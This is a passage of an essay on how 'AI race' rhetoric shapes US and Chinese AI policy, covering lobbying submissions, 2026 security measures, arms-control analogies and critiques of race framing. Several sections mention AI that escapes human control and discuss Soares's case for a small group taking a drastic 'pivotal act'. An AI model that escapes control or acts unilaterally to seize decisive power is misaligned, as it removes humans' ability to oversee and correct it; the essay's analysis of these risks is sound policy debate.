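Companies used the same language when they asked for lighter regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes the proposals they sent to the government in March 2025. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and complained that a patchwork of state laws could weaken American leadership. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on the most capable models. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, though it also wanted federal agencies to be able to test powerful systems.

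In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the China specialist Samm Sacks calls it an open secret in Washington that people can get almost any proposal through by linking it to China. The article accepts that some of the people who cite China to argue against regulation believe the argument. The companies' submissions show which reasons they expected to work on this administration, but not who believes them. A company that disliked regulation would have looked for some argument against it even if China had no AI industry. The submissions also don't show that the argument changed any official's mind, since many Republicans wanted less regulation anyway.

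The argument clearly failed on one occasion. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which lobbyists had defended as necessary to compete with China. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

Chinese leaders use competitive language too. In 2018 President Xi Jinping told officials to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. In 2023 China dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, but kept security assessments and strict content rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* draws a parallel with American deregulation, but notes that the evidence is circumstantial because China's internal debates are not public.

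### Two messages in one summer

In the summer of 2026 the US government began to treat American models as a danger as well as an asset. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that praised the government's refusal to burden AI companies with regulation, but asked them to give security agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed mandatory export controls on two of Anthropic's models, barring foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to both models until the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

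People who appealed to the nation or to humanity that year and the year before wanted to put decisions in very different hands.

| Argument | Who made it | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| A patchwork of state laws will weaken America against China | OpenAI and Google, March 2025 | Washington, with much left to the companies |
| The most capable models are a matter of national security | Trump administration, June 2026 | Security agencies and the Commerce Department |
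| Restricting open-weight models will cost America its lead | Nvidia and more than 100 other companies, July 2026 | The companies |
| Automated AI research could outrun human control | Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Governments, acting together |

(An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run.)

A state can seek international restraint while limiting what it sells to a rival. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties while each restricted its sales to the other, and a state may have to show that it can compete before a rival will bargain. The Internet Governance Project nonetheless finds it incoherent to ask for international restraint while trying to keep advanced chips from China, the country whose agreement would matter most. That criticism is fairer if the people asking for restraint have no idea what China would want in return.

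On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. The day after the announcement, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported. The incident channel could still stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. It does not commit either side to slow down, and neither government had announced a limit on training or releasing models.

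### The case for speaking of nations

The rivalry is real, and critics of race language generally admit it. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist at the Asia Society, acknowledges it in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* before disputing that either country can win a permanent advantage. National language can also raise a lot of money. After Kennedy promised in 1961 to land a man on the Moon, NASA's budget rose to more than 4 per cent of federal spending. Only states can make treaties, so an AI worker who wants China to accept limits has to persuade a government to ask for them. A government is more likely to listen if she can explain how the country would benefit.

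Some specialists think a faster race could be safer. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is when neither side knows how far the other has got, so a quick and open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage answers that speed is itself the danger, because it makes companies and countries neglect safety. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which a state that thinks it is racing for its survival is unlikely to offer. In the same collection, James Fearon doubts that even a large lead in AI would let one nuclear power safely attack another. Karl Mueller adds that a state might strike first merely because it feared that its rival was about to gain that ability. Such fears can be badly mistaken, as the missile gap showed.

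Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in that collection, doubt that a traditional arms treaty would work, because civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would have to see each side's secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for instance by giving them different hardware. Companies would join to keep access to government customers. A national decision about AI would therefore need firms' cooperation, unlike the Soviet-American missile treaties.

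### A race without a finish line

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about describing AI development as a race in their 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. The first danger they identified was that the language alone might make cooperation harder and start a race where there had been none. The second was that a real race might lead developers to neglect safety, and the third was that winning it might concentrate power in the winner's hands.

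Arbel and Tokson add that an AI race has no finish line. The Apollo programme ended with a flag on the Moon, but AI companies will keep improving their models, and rivals learn from each advance. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how it worked, but competitors learned from its success what to aim for, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson argue that a lead could become permanent only if the leader used it to disable or subjugate its rival, and that a politician who wants that ought to say so. They want the United States to weigh the costs and benefits of regulating AI, as it does for medicines and power plants.

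A state can benefit from leading a contest even if the contest has no finish line. If it is always six months ahead in finding software flaws, it can fix its own before an enemy exploits them. The argument that there is no finish line is also weakest in the case people fear most, where AI systems improve themselves quickly and a short lead might grow instead of shrinking. Arbel and Tokson expect shortages of chips and electricity to slow such a process. They may be right, but the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* think that automated research could be close. Both those who want to speed up development and those who want to slow it down can cite that forecast as a reason.

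*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes how people behave from what they stand to gain. Companies that say they are racing and move as fast as they can are in one sense racing, but going fast may still be bad for them because the prize may be a system that nobody can control. Other critics object to reducing the contest to two countries. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and argues that describing the contest as American–Chinese overlooks the rules that much of the rest of the world is developing. Those countries may have little say over when a frontier model is released, but they can decide how people use it within their borders.

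### Whoever is at ground zero

People who believe that the fate of humanity is at stake can draw opposite conclusions about their own role. Some may think the decision is too large for them and belongs with governments. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* mostly took this view, as did the four physicists who, when asked in 1945 about using the atomic bomb, said they had no special competence. Others may think they have to decide themselves because no one above them can.

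In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Nate Soares writes that he would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Because none exists, he writes, preventing a catastrophe "falls to whoever happens to find themselves at ground zero". A small group might have to perform what he calls a pivotal act, a step drastic enough to stop anyone else from destroying the world with AI. Soares argues that the group must not impose its own values, or those of its company or country, and that once the danger has passed it must hand the future to some process that leaves room for moral progress.

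These limits are sincerely meant but hard to enforce, because the group itself would judge when the danger had passed. Soares takes comfort in thinking that people able to solve the technical problem will probably also be wise enough to give up power. The history of science does not strongly support this, and the unilateralist's curse is a reason to doubt it, because the first group willing to act may be the one that most overestimates its own plan. People reach ground zero by building the technology, often after deciding that someone worse would otherwise build it, so they do not simply "find themselves" there.

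If the signatories ask governments for a way to slow down and no government provides one, the decisions stay with the companies that employ them. A junior engineer may have done all she can by then, but a chief executive who signed still has to choose whether to release the next model, even if he has said that humanity should decide.

Commenters on Soares's essay disagreed mainly about whether states could act in time. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the essay, thought there might be only one to five years between AI that matches the best human scientists and AI that far surpasses them, too little time to build new international institutions. Another commenter replied that states can move faster than that suggests. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in August 1968, and governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The Soviet Union also signed it, but then secretly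 ran the largest biological weapons programme in history for most of the next two decades.
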